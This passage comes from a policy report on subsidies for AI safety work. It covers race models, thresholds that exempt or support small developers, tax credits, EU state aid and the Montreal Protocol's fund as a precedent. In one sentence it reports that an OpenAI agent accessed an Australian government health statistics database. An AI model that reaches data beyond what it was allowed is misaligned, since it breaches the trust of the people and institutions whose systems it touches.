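N is the number of developers and r is the monthly interest rate. The interest rate is multiplied by three because each developer bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. If the industry chose a single speed for everyone, it would accept a month's delay to reduce the danger by only 0.0025. More safety research changes none of these numbers. It reduces the amount of danger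 that another month of waiting would remove, so developers go faster until another month would again remove 0.083.

The common limit in the table reduces risk so much because it almost stops capability research. At the original safety share, capability research falls to 0.06 percent of compute and the period lengthens from 18 to 69 months. A limit allowed to delay the end of the period by at most 12 months gives a risk of 47 percent. That is still lower than the risk when developers race with a 25 percent safety share, but the reduction is much smaller than under the limit in the table.

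The model probably exaggerates how freely developers can speed up. If a developer puts 25 percent of its compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research, it has none left to serve customers. The developers in Gan's model accept this because the model leaves out the money they earn from customers during the period, whereas a real developer would soon have trouble paying for its chips. On the other hand, 75 percent is the most compute they can put into capability research at that safety share, so they might have gone even faster without that limit.

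Gan also imposes the safety shares without a subsidy to pay for them. A real subsidy would first have to get developers to move that much compute to safety, which is the additionality problem again. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026, according to company figures that Gan cites in another paper, so a 25 percent share of all compute would be a very large change.

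*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares possible sources of extra safety compute. It uses the same starting figures but looks at a single developer under a regulator. Suppose capability research continues at its original speed and customers give up enough compute for a steady safety share of just under 15 percent. If the developer does more of the safety research early on, with the same loss to customers, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. The racing developers end up with a slightly higher risk than this, even with a 25 percent safety share.

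Taking compute for safety from capability research also slows that research, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In one comparison, a unit of safety compute removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when the period ends. Taking the compute from customers is a smaller sacrifice if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the period ends.

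A subsidy can't quickly buy more chips. Anthropic gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance. In the short run, a developer that accepts money for safety computing has to take the chips from customers or from capability research. A government that wanted to slow the race could pay only for chips taken from capability research, but this would be hard to check because developers could relabel their work.

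Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about safety research. In their model, two firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the most capable AI model is above the threshold.

Faster safety progress makes it easier for these firms to hold back, because the safety threshold rises faster and staying at it becomes more profitable. Two firms that stay exactly at the threshold forever are each worth 1/(r − g × m) times their current yearly profit. Here r is the yearly interest rate, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed, and m is how fast each firm's profit grows when both advance at full speed. If r is 10 percent and m is 5 percent, raising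 g from 0.2 to 0.8 raises each firm's value from about 11 to about 17 times its current yearly profit.

However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as the maximum speed of development. As in Gan's model, safety work also makes racing more attractive if it lowers the danger of being above the threshold without raising the threshold. The two models differ mainly because Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period and can't reward a rival for slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer firms can hide their latest models from each other. Public testing might therefore help a little if it revealed how far each developer had got.

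So far, policy has mostly addressed safety measures rather than speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but sets no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, such audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but every developer still has the same reason to hurry.

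### Providers and their business customers

A subsidy can also fail because one company's safety work replaces another's. In Tsoy's model, which covers only everyday errors, each firm that builds on a provider's AI wants its product to reach a certain level of safety training, and it does only the part that the provider hasn't already done.

If the target is 100 units and the provider's training is worth 40 to the firm, the firm adds 60. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 50, the firm cuts its own work to 50 and the total is still 100. The public has paid for training the firm would have done anyway.

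A subsidy to the firms raises the target itself. The target is proportional to (1/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the firm's cost per unit of safety training and β (unrelated to the β in the race) is how quickly extra training reduces accidents. If β is 1 and the government pays half the cost, the target rises from 100 to 141. Cheaper training makes the firms less willing to pay for the provider's work, so the provider may do less, but the firms make up the difference with their own training.

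This stops working once the provider's own work exceeds the target. If the provider supplies 120 units, for example, a small subsidy to the firms achieves nothing, so the money has to go to the provider instead.

A legal safety minimum doesn't reduce safety investment in Tsoy's model either, and it needs no subsidy. But a minimum that is too strict may lead firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but they have to be funded.

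### How people behaved in a race

The people who run AI companies may not behave like the developers in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an online race game in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which were split if the players tied.

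Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback, in which a player who had won or tied lost everything. The risk reached its maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, only if a player chose Unsafe in every round. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found practically no difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

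The prize helps to explain this. In a nine-round race where both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who switches to Unsafe just once wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 points, but has a 6.7 percent risk of losing them if the maximum risk is 60 percent. The player's average score is then 103 points, and it is still about 99 if the maximum risk is 90 percent. In the 60 percent case, a government would have to pay this player about 44 points to stay safe, which is almost half the prize.

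After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had roughly 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a lead of one step cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

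Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and encourage cooperation. Their experiment didn't test this, because every group faced the same competition and nobody received a subsidy. The players also risked only their own points, whereas an AI disaster would harm other people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) runs the same game with language models and with more than two companies. It reports more extreme behaviour from the models, so the results may depend heavily on who is playing.

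### The assumptions that decide the answer

A government considering offering developers cheap compute would most need to know θ, but nobody has measured it for dangerous models. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which a language model's harmlessness improved with size about as fast as its helpfulness, which suggests a mild trade-off. That research only covered a chatbot's answers, though, and the trade-off may well be steeper for catastrophic risks, because more dangerous models need extra tests and security. Until there is better evidence, subsidizing compute without restricting its use is a poor way to promote safety.

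The risk also depends heavily on how much a head start helps. In Gan's model, a developer with two rivals wins the prize a third of the time when all three are level, and 55 percent of the time when it is a year ahead of both. If a head start mattered half as much, the developers would put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research and the risk would be 49 percent. That would lower the risk more than raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent. If a head start mattered twice as much, the risk would be 81 percent.

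Certified subsidies and penalties both need an auditor who can tell a careful developer from a careless one. In the invented race, a developer that cuts corners gives up a $5 million subsidy to gain $4 million. If the auditor wrongly certifies more than one in five careless developers, cutting corners pays. A $10 million subsidy would work until the auditor wrongly certified three in five, but it would cost the public twice as much. Penalties of the same size fail at the same error rates. The most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe are not yet feasible, so a first programme would probably have to certify things that are easier to check, such as whether outside testers had enough time and access.

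A generous subsidy could also change the number of developers, which Jensen and colleagues hold fixed, by keeping a struggling developer in the race or attracting a new one. If any developer can cause a disaster, a newcomer is another source of danger, even if it spends its grant carefully. If only the winner's system is dangerous, the newcomer matters mainly because it puts pressure on the others.

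## Should small developers be paid, exempted or served for free?

A government can ease the burden on small developers by paying part of their compliance costs, exempting them from the duty, setting lighter duties or fees, or doing some of the work for free. Nobody seems to have compared these four approaches for AI developers, so the evidence consists of legal texts, political arguments and hypothetical examples.

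| Relief | Safety work | Cost to the public | Incentive to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Continues, if the duty stays | A share of every bill | Depends on how the support ends |
| Exemption | Becomes voluntary | No direct cost | A penalty for crossing the threshold |
| Lighter duties or fees | Continues in a reduced form | Small, mostly lost fees | A smaller penalty at each step |
| Free shared services | Continues and may improve | High at first, then low per company | No penalty if companies of any size can use them |

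### The thresholds

American states mostly exempt developers based on company size, while Europe exempts them based on model size. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their full duties only on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Illinois' SB 315 otherwise resembles California's law and probably uses the same test, though this is unconfirmed.

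The EU applies the AI Act's strictest duties to models that pose a systemic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. CSIS explains that the EU's AI Office can also designate models below that threshold, so staying under it doesn't guarantee an exemption.

| Law or bill | Model test | Company test | Status |
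|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the full duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | In force from January 2027 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Proposed |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Over $5 million in computing costs | Over $100 million in computing costs within 12 months | Proposed |
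| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | None | In force |

According to CSIS, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore cover about six times as many models. Both counts are probably too low, since developers often keep their training compute secret.

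### The dispute over 10^25 operations

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law in June 2026 for models above 10^25 operations. It would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would examine developers, who could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

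David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft on October 17. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. A year earlier, he had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to its own advantage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

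On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, renewed the call for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their models, and that a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI. He wants a law to cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. One part of the law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

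Some of these duties would be heavy for a small company. Two full-time evaluators would equal 7 percent of a staff of 30, but only 0.04 percent of a staff of 5,000. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and Sacks argued the same day that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms.

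How many start-ups the bill would reach depends on whether it keeps the company test from Anthropic's June proposal. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calling the draft a translation of the June ideas into legislative language. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the test survived. If it did, a start-up with $50 million in AI revenue would owe nothing until that revenue had grown tenfold, unless it spent more than $1 billion on research and development.

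If the draft dropped the company test, Sacks has a strong case. California's failed SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a computing cost of $100 million, and 10^25 operations with a cost of $10 million. Many start-ups can raise $10 million, and more of them will reach 10^25 operations as chips get cheaper.

Sacks is also right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier, but a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, and better training methods keep raising what a developer can achieve with the same compute. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued in the same post that the two companies already have a reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to massive product-liability claims.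 This reason is much weaker for a start-up with $20 million, which could pay only 2 percent of a $1 billion claim.

### The case for revenue tests

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers thresholds based on revenue to thresholds based on compute. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) point out that several companies may train the same model in turn. If one company spends $40 million on basic training and another spends $10 million refining the result, it's unclear whether the second company's model cost $10 million or $50 million. They estimate that as much as 90 percent of the true cost comes before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. A compute threshold also goes out of date as computers improve. They argue revenue shows that a company can afford lawyers and auditors.

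This is a good argument about who can pay, but it has little to do with which models are dangerous. In Appenzeller and Perault's main example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek refined an existing open-weight model with about a million worked answers that another model had produced. The final run probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the model might have cost close to $1 billion. They use the example to show how hard it is to assign costs, but it also shows how cheaply a small company can build on capabilities that larger ones paid to develop.

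The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the decision to use revenue as the test. They criticise a Colorado proposal for a $5 million threshold because it would cover many start-ups, and suggest considering much higher figures, including the $100 billion in a Texas proposal. Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so a $100 billion threshold would exempt one of the two companies that Sacks says have a duopoly at the frontier.

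Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that such thresholds would spare, and its head advises Trump on science and technology, according to Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Anthropic also has an interest, because it could afford costs that might hold back smaller rivals. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to get cost figures from somebody else, though neither interest makes the arguments wrong.

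### A small company with a dangerous model

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large models the bill covered. Biology is the obvious example. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later repealed, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

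Suppose a company with 40 employees and $15 million in revenue downloads an open-weight model and spends $2 million training it further on data about viruses, to sell to vaccine makers. The original developer has already paid for most of the model's general ability. The new training may weaken its original safeguards. The finished model could help a vaccine researcher, but it might also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

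This company is far below the revenue thresholds in California and New York. It might also avoid the European duties. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Expert testing might cost a small developer $1 million and save it perhaps $300,000 in expected lawsuits and lost customers. If the law exempts the developer, the developer skips the tests. If the government pays 80 percent, the developer's cost falls to $200,000 and testing is worthwhile even without a legal duty. Combining the subsidy with a duty is more reliable, because the tests don't depend on how the developer estimates its legal risk.

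Covering every small developer in this way would be wasteful. If 500 companies each had to pay for the $1 million test and only one had a dangerous model, they would spend $500 million to find it. If an automated test first screened all 500 models at $10,000 each, the price limit in O'Keefe and Frazier's pathogen example, and only ten suspicious ones went to experts for the $1 million test, the total would be $15 million. However, the screen would probably miss some dangerous models.

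California considered a way to bring small developers back under the law. An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if poorly funded developers or those behind the frontier might create a substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general would still have needed new legislation to apply the law to them. Lawmakers dropped the reporting requirement. The EU's power of designation is faster, but officials can use it only if they learn about the model in time.

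### Just below and just above $500 million

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $499 million, keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, and would spend $6 million a year on compliance if the law applied. With a full exemption below $500 million, it spends nothing. If its revenue then rises by $2 million, it earns $400,000 more but must spend $6 million on compliance, leaving it $5.6 million worse off. Its profit doesn't exceed the original level until revenue passes $529 million.

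A slow-growing company might delay a contract until January to stay under the threshold. A company that grows by 40 percent would go from $499 million to about $699 million and earn almost $40 million more, so the $6 million wouldn't deter it from growing. Successful AI developers have tended to grow fast, so the threshold probably changes the plans of only a few. The lack of safety work at companies below it is the more serious problem.

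Now suppose the duty applies to companies of every size, and the government pays part of the compliance cost. It pays 80 percent for a company with revenue of up to $100 million. The share then falls by one percentage point for each extra $10 million of revenue and reaches zero at $900 million.

| | Revenue of $499 million | Revenue of $501 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption: company pays | $0 | $6 million |
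| Full exemption: required safety work | None | All |
| Taper: company pays | $3.594 million | $3.606 million |
| Taper: government pays | $2.406 million | $2.394 million |
| Taper: required safety work | All | All |

Crossing $500 million now costs the company $12,000 in lost support but brings in $400,000 in extra profit. The public pays about $2.4 million a year to support this one company, whereas the exemption cost the public nothing. In this design, companies do the safety work because the law requires it, and the support makes it reasonable to impose that requirement on smaller companies.

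The taper has two weaknesses. First, a company with $10 million in revenue and the same $6 million bill would still owe $1.2 million, or 12 percent of its revenue, so the smallest firms would also need lighter duties or free services. Second, a company that pays only a fifth of the bill has little reason to look for a cheaper auditor. A fixed-sum voucher avoids this second problem because the company pays whatever the auditor charges above the voucher's value.

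### Lighter duties and lower fees

California's SB 53 already works partly in tiers. It gives some duties to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, although CSIS describes it as covering only developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. All these developers must publish a report when they release such a model, notify the state of critical safety incidents and respect protections for whistleblowers. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Crossing the revenue threshold therefore adds fewer duties than it would if developers below it were fully exempt. The tiers do little for very small companies, few of which could pay for a training run of that size.

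The EU AI Act gives relief to small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and pay lower fees when an outside body must assess a product. They also get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to extend much of this relief to larger firms called small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.

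Part of the relief is a lower ceiling on fines. For many violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. The ceiling is therefore €600,000 for a company with €20 million in turnover and €4.5 million for a small mid-cap with €150 million. Lower fines make it cheaper to break the law, so they work against the safety benefit of lower assessment fees, which make it cheaper to comply.

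Most of this help is for makers of systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring. It doesn't exempt a small developer whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small providers of general-purpose models to comply. It is sensible to simplify compliance rather than exempt small developers, because a simpler form saves time without removing the test.

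### Tax credits for companies that make losses

An ordinary tax credit does not immediately help a loss-making start-up, which usually owes no profit tax. Suppose a start-up loses $20 million a year and spends $4 million on safety research. A 25 percent credit is nominally worth $1 million, but the company receives none of it this year.

American companies can generally carry an unused research credit forward for up to 20 years. If the start-up makes its first profit in eight years and its investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, the $1 million is worth about $467,000 today. If it has a one-in-four chance of getting that far, the expected value is about $117,000, or less than 3 cents for each dollar of research. A profitable frontier developer would get the full 25 cents at once. The ordinary credit therefore gives the least help to the kind of company that, in studies of other industries,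 responded most strongly to support.

A refundable credit would pay the start-up $1 million in cash. The United States does something similar on a small scale with its general research credit. A company with less than $5 million in receipts, and none from more than five years ago, can set up to $500,000 a year of the credit against payroll taxes, which it owes even when it makes a loss. Britain goes further and pays loss-making small and medium-sized companies up to about £27 for every £100 they spend on research, provided research is at least 30 percent of their spending. It caps the payment according to the company's payroll taxes, which makes it harder for a company with no real staff to claim.

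Even a refundable credit arrives only after the company has spent the money and filed its tax return. A start-up with three months of cash left may not be able to wait. A grant or voucher paid in advance would suit it better, though officials would then have to decide which companies deserve one.

### Europe's scale of support

EU state-aid rules limit how much public money a company can receive, so that governments don't outbid each other to help their own firms. The limits are higher for smaller firms. Article 25 of the General Block Exemption Regulation sets the share of a research project that a government may fund without first asking the European Commission for approval.

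| Kind of project | Large company | Medium-sized company | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Industrial research with widely shared results | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Experimental development | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Experimental development with widely shared results | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Industrial research looks for new knowledge that could lead to better products, such as a new way to detect deception in a model. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to build or improve a product, such as a filter for a company's own chatbot. A small company could receive up to €700,000 towards a €1 million industrial research project on detecting deception, or €800,000 if it shared the results widely. The limits for a large company would be €500,000 and €650,000. The scale favours small firms, open results and early-stage research, which fits the case for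 safety subsidies well.

The categories also create small, sudden drops in support. A company that grows from small to medium-sized, by passing 50 staff or €10 million in both turnover and assets, loses up to €100,000 of support on this project. But the EU normally changes a company's category only after it has been over the limit for two years in a row, so one good year doesn't reduce its support.

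Under another article of the same regulation, a government can pay the entire cost of outside advice, testing and certification for a small or medium-sized company, up to €220,000 over three years. At The Future Society's prices, this would cover two of the cheapest outside evaluations but only about half of the most expensive one.

These percentages are ceilings, and no government has to pay them. The regulation also excludes most companies "in difficulty", a category that includes many that have lost more than half of their share capital. Small and medium-sized firms less than three years old are excepted from the share capital test. A four-year-old start-up that has spent most of its investors' money on chips could therefore be ineligible. The current regulation runs until the end of 2026, and its successor may change the figures.

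### Free tests, templates and computing time

Free services make the most sense when many companies need the same thing. Suppose a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks costs $5 million to create and $50,000 to run. If 40 developers each created and ran their own, they would spend $202 million. A public laboratory that created one test and ran it on all 40 models would spend $7 million. The actual saving would be smaller, since some companies would buy a test or borrow a published one. Amodei says Anthropic publishes safety methods partly so that other companies will adopt them, but a small company still needs someone who knows how to use them.

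A public laboratory also has limited staff, so it needs a rule for which models to test first. It should probably start with those that look most dangerous, whatever the size of the developer. If large developers use the laboratory too, it can charge them a fee that rises with revenue, so that companies with billions in cash don't get free tests.

Small companies may avoid a public laboratory if it reports bad results straight to the regulator. But if the laboratory keeps every result secret, a company could release a model that the laboratory knows is dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators 72 hours to tell the US Commerce Department about an imminent threat. A public laboratory could follow the same rule for the worst results and otherwise give the company a few weeks to fix the fault. It should leave the final decision on compliance to another body, since it may have advised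 the company on how to pass.

Templates cost much less. An official sample safety framework and a standard incident form could save a small company many hours of legal work. However, a company can copy a framework in an afternoon without doing any of the checks it describes, so templates work best alongside real tests.

Free computing time needs tighter conditions. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute can make developers less safe when they can use it for performance as well as safety. A government can avoid this by offering the compute inside a public testing facility, where developers can evaluate their models but can't train new ones. Even then, a developer may switch its own chips from testing to capability research.

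### Rich parents and divided companies

Any relief for small companies gives large ones a reason to appear small. A technology company with $40 billion in revenue could put its AI research into a subsidiary with 30 employees and no sales. If officials looked only at the subsidiary, it would escape California's full duties and qualify for Europe's highest rate of support. A developer with $800 million in revenue could also split into two companies with $400 million each.

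California covers both cases by adding together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, the companies under the same control. The EU's definition of a small company goes further. It counts all the staff and turnover of any company that controls the applicant or that the applicant controls, plus a proportional share for any company that owns between 25 and 50 percent of the applicant. If a firm with €10 billion in turnover owns 40 percent of a start-up, the start-up has to add €4 billion to its own turnover and is no longer small.

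As an exception, venture capital funds can generally hold up to half of a start-up without affecting its status, provided they don't control it. This protects ordinary start-ups, but it also lets a company with €300 million from investors, 45 employees and no sales count as small. Anthropic's second company test, $1 billion in research and development, would cover only the richest start-ups of this kind. For subsidies, a limit on cash in the bank would be more useful because it directly measures whether the company can pay for its own tests.

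Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI, while California counts all revenue. A conglomerate with $100 billion in sales, $200 million of it from AI, and $800 million in AI research spending would fall outside Anthropic's proposal, although it could easily afford to comply. It could also keep its AI revenue low on paper by including the model free with other software, whereas total revenue is harder to manipulate.

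Ownership tests can't catch every form of dependence. A cloud provider might supply most of a start-up's chips in return for a share of future sales, without owning any of the company. Officials could require start-ups applying for support to disclose such contracts, and reduce the payment when a partner has already agreed to cover part of the cost. If a start-up hides the contract, officials should be able to recover the money from both companies.

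## How should support differ between rich and poor countries?

Some governments can't afford relief for small developers, so what a safety subsidy can achieve depends on a country's income. It also depends on what the country's AI companies do. No country seems to be receiving foreign money for its AI developers' compliance costs, so this section draws on treaties, UN proposals, an environmental fund and hypothetical examples.

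### Three kinds of country

The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Countries in the top tier train large models, while those in the bottom tier have unreliable internet connections, little computing power and usually no national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries (a UN category for the poorest states) had no such strategy. Three groups are enough for safety subsidies: rich countries with frontier developers, countries that pay for a national developer, and poor countries whose companies mostly adapt foreign models.

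The United States is the main example of a rich country with frontier developers. These developers have money too, so public funds do the most good when spent on open research and independent tests. Other countries share the benefits of this work, as well as the harm when safeguards fail. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The US government has much more power over OpenAI than the Australian government does, which is a good reason for the host country to pay for public tests or make its developers pay.

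A government that funds a national AI developer, as South Korea does with about $3.5 billion, can make safety work a condition of the funding. Requiring the developer to spend 2 percent on outside tests and published safety research would provide about $70 million for that work at no extra cost to the public. Smaller countries could share a testing laboratory. President Macron told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own models, and that countries should not "depend on a handful of private actors" to audit them, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). These aims could conflict, because helping more developers catch up may intensify the AI race.

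In a poor country, a typical subsidy recipient might be a company that adapts an open-weight model to answer patients' questions in Swahili. The original developer may have tested the model mostly in English. A subsidy could pay for tests in local languages, a system for reporting failures, and training to help officials understand a foreign developer's safety report. It would do little to reduce the risks from the most dangerous models, which are built elsewhere. A tax credit would be nearly useless to a company with no profits, and the government may have no money for grants.

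Requiring every government to spend the same share of national income on safety subsidies would favour rich countries. At 0.01 percent, a country with an income of $30 trillion would spend $3 billion, while one with an income of $15 billion would spend $1.5 million, roughly what The Future Society expected compliance to cost for a single very large model. Requiring governments to pay a fixed share of each developer's safety costs would be no fairer, because most of the money would go to companies in rich countries, which could then sell their subsidised models in poor ones.

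### How the Multilateral Fund pays for compliance

The closest precedent for paying poorer countries' compliance costs comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that made countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 1991, its Multilateral Fund has helped developing countries meet their obligations.

A developing country qualifies under the treaty's Article 5 if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main chemicals the treaty first covered. There are 147 such countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). Article 10 provides funding for their "agreed incremental costs". An incremental cost is the amount that compliance adds to what a company or country would have spent anyway.

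The treaty's members have agreed on a list of eligible costs, which includes patents and the conversion of existing factories. Under the Ozone Secretariat's current text of the list, the fund pays higher running costs only for a transition period. The rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Appendices to Decision II/8 ("financial mechanism")* favour the cheapest effective option, taking the country's industrial strategy into account. Officials also consider any savings from the change.

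Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $400,000 of new equipment and a $50,000 patent licence. The new coolant costs an extra $60,000 a year, which the fund covers for two years, and the equipment saves $70,000 of electricity over the same period. The grant is

$400,000 + $50,000 + 2 × $60,000 − $70,000 = $500,000

If the company also wants to double its output, it pays for the expansion itself. The grant in this example is invented, but it is close to the real average. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, or about $425,000 per project.

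Developed countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget, which is based mainly on national income. Article 10 requires this money to be additional to other transfers, so donors are not supposed to take it from existing aid. An executive committee approves the spending, with seven members from recipient countries and seven from donors.

The fund's budget grew from $160 million for 1991–1993 to a record $965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026, countries agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left unspent from earlier budgets, according to the Ozone Secretariat. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. The agreed budget covers 41 to 57 percent of that. In 2025, the Environmental Investigation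 Agency, a campaign group, had complained that the fund was spending too little of its money. An AI fund could also underspend if poor countries had too few auditors and officials to use its grants.

The world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Recipient countries have also used less of the climate-warming HFC gases since 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) credits the fund with helping countries avoid emitting more than 51 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, for $3.6 billion in grants. That is about 7 cents a tonne. The full cost was higher because companies and governments also spent their own money. The treaty's legal limits and trade restrictions also contributed to the reductions.

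### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a refrigerator factory, which can buy a different coolant, an AI developer can't buy a proven method for making a highly capable model safe. Even substitute coolants have caused new problems. Many companies replaced ozone-depleting gases with HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce those as well. A fund that paid for one method of AI alignment in 50 countries could spread a mistake just as widely.

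Progress on AI safety is also much harder to measure. The Environmental Investigation Agency puts recipient countries' total use of HCFCs, an older family of coolants, at 12,857 tonnes, weighted by the damage each gas does to the ozone layer. Nobody can add up the danger from a country's AI models this way. Scientists can also check countries' reports against measurements of the air. For HFC-23, one of the most powerful greenhouse gases under the treaty, they found a gap between reported and observed emissions that experts still can't fully explain. There is no similar physical measurement to show whether an AI developer has overstated its safety work.

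It is possible to count what AI programmes do, but the counts may reveal little about safety. Guterres's United Nations report praises a German training course for officials, and states that over 87 percent of graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. Governments that send staff on such a course have probably already decided to write a strategy, and a strategy alone doesn't make any model safer.

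The Multilateral Fund's task will probably also shrink. Its estimated needs fall to between $600 million and $700 million for 2033–2035, according to allAfrica. AI safety work has no end date, and more capable models will probably need more testing, so donors would find it harder to promise to pay "all agreed incremental costs".

The two cases also differ legally. The ozone treaty sets limits for poor countries and provides for funding to help meet them. No comparable treaty sets AI safety duties for poor countries. A Kenyan company, for example, might have to follow European rules to sell in Europe, but Europe has made no general promise to cover the company's costs.

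The Multilateral Fund is most useful as a precedent for work with known methods and results that can be checked. It pays for regulators, reporting systems and technicians' training as well as factory equipment, and an AI fund could do the same. The AI fund could agree a price for testing a medical chatbot in two languages or for running an incident-reporting office for three years. It should leave exploratory safety research to competitive grants, because nobody can calculate the extra cost of a discovery in advance.

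### The UN's proposed fund

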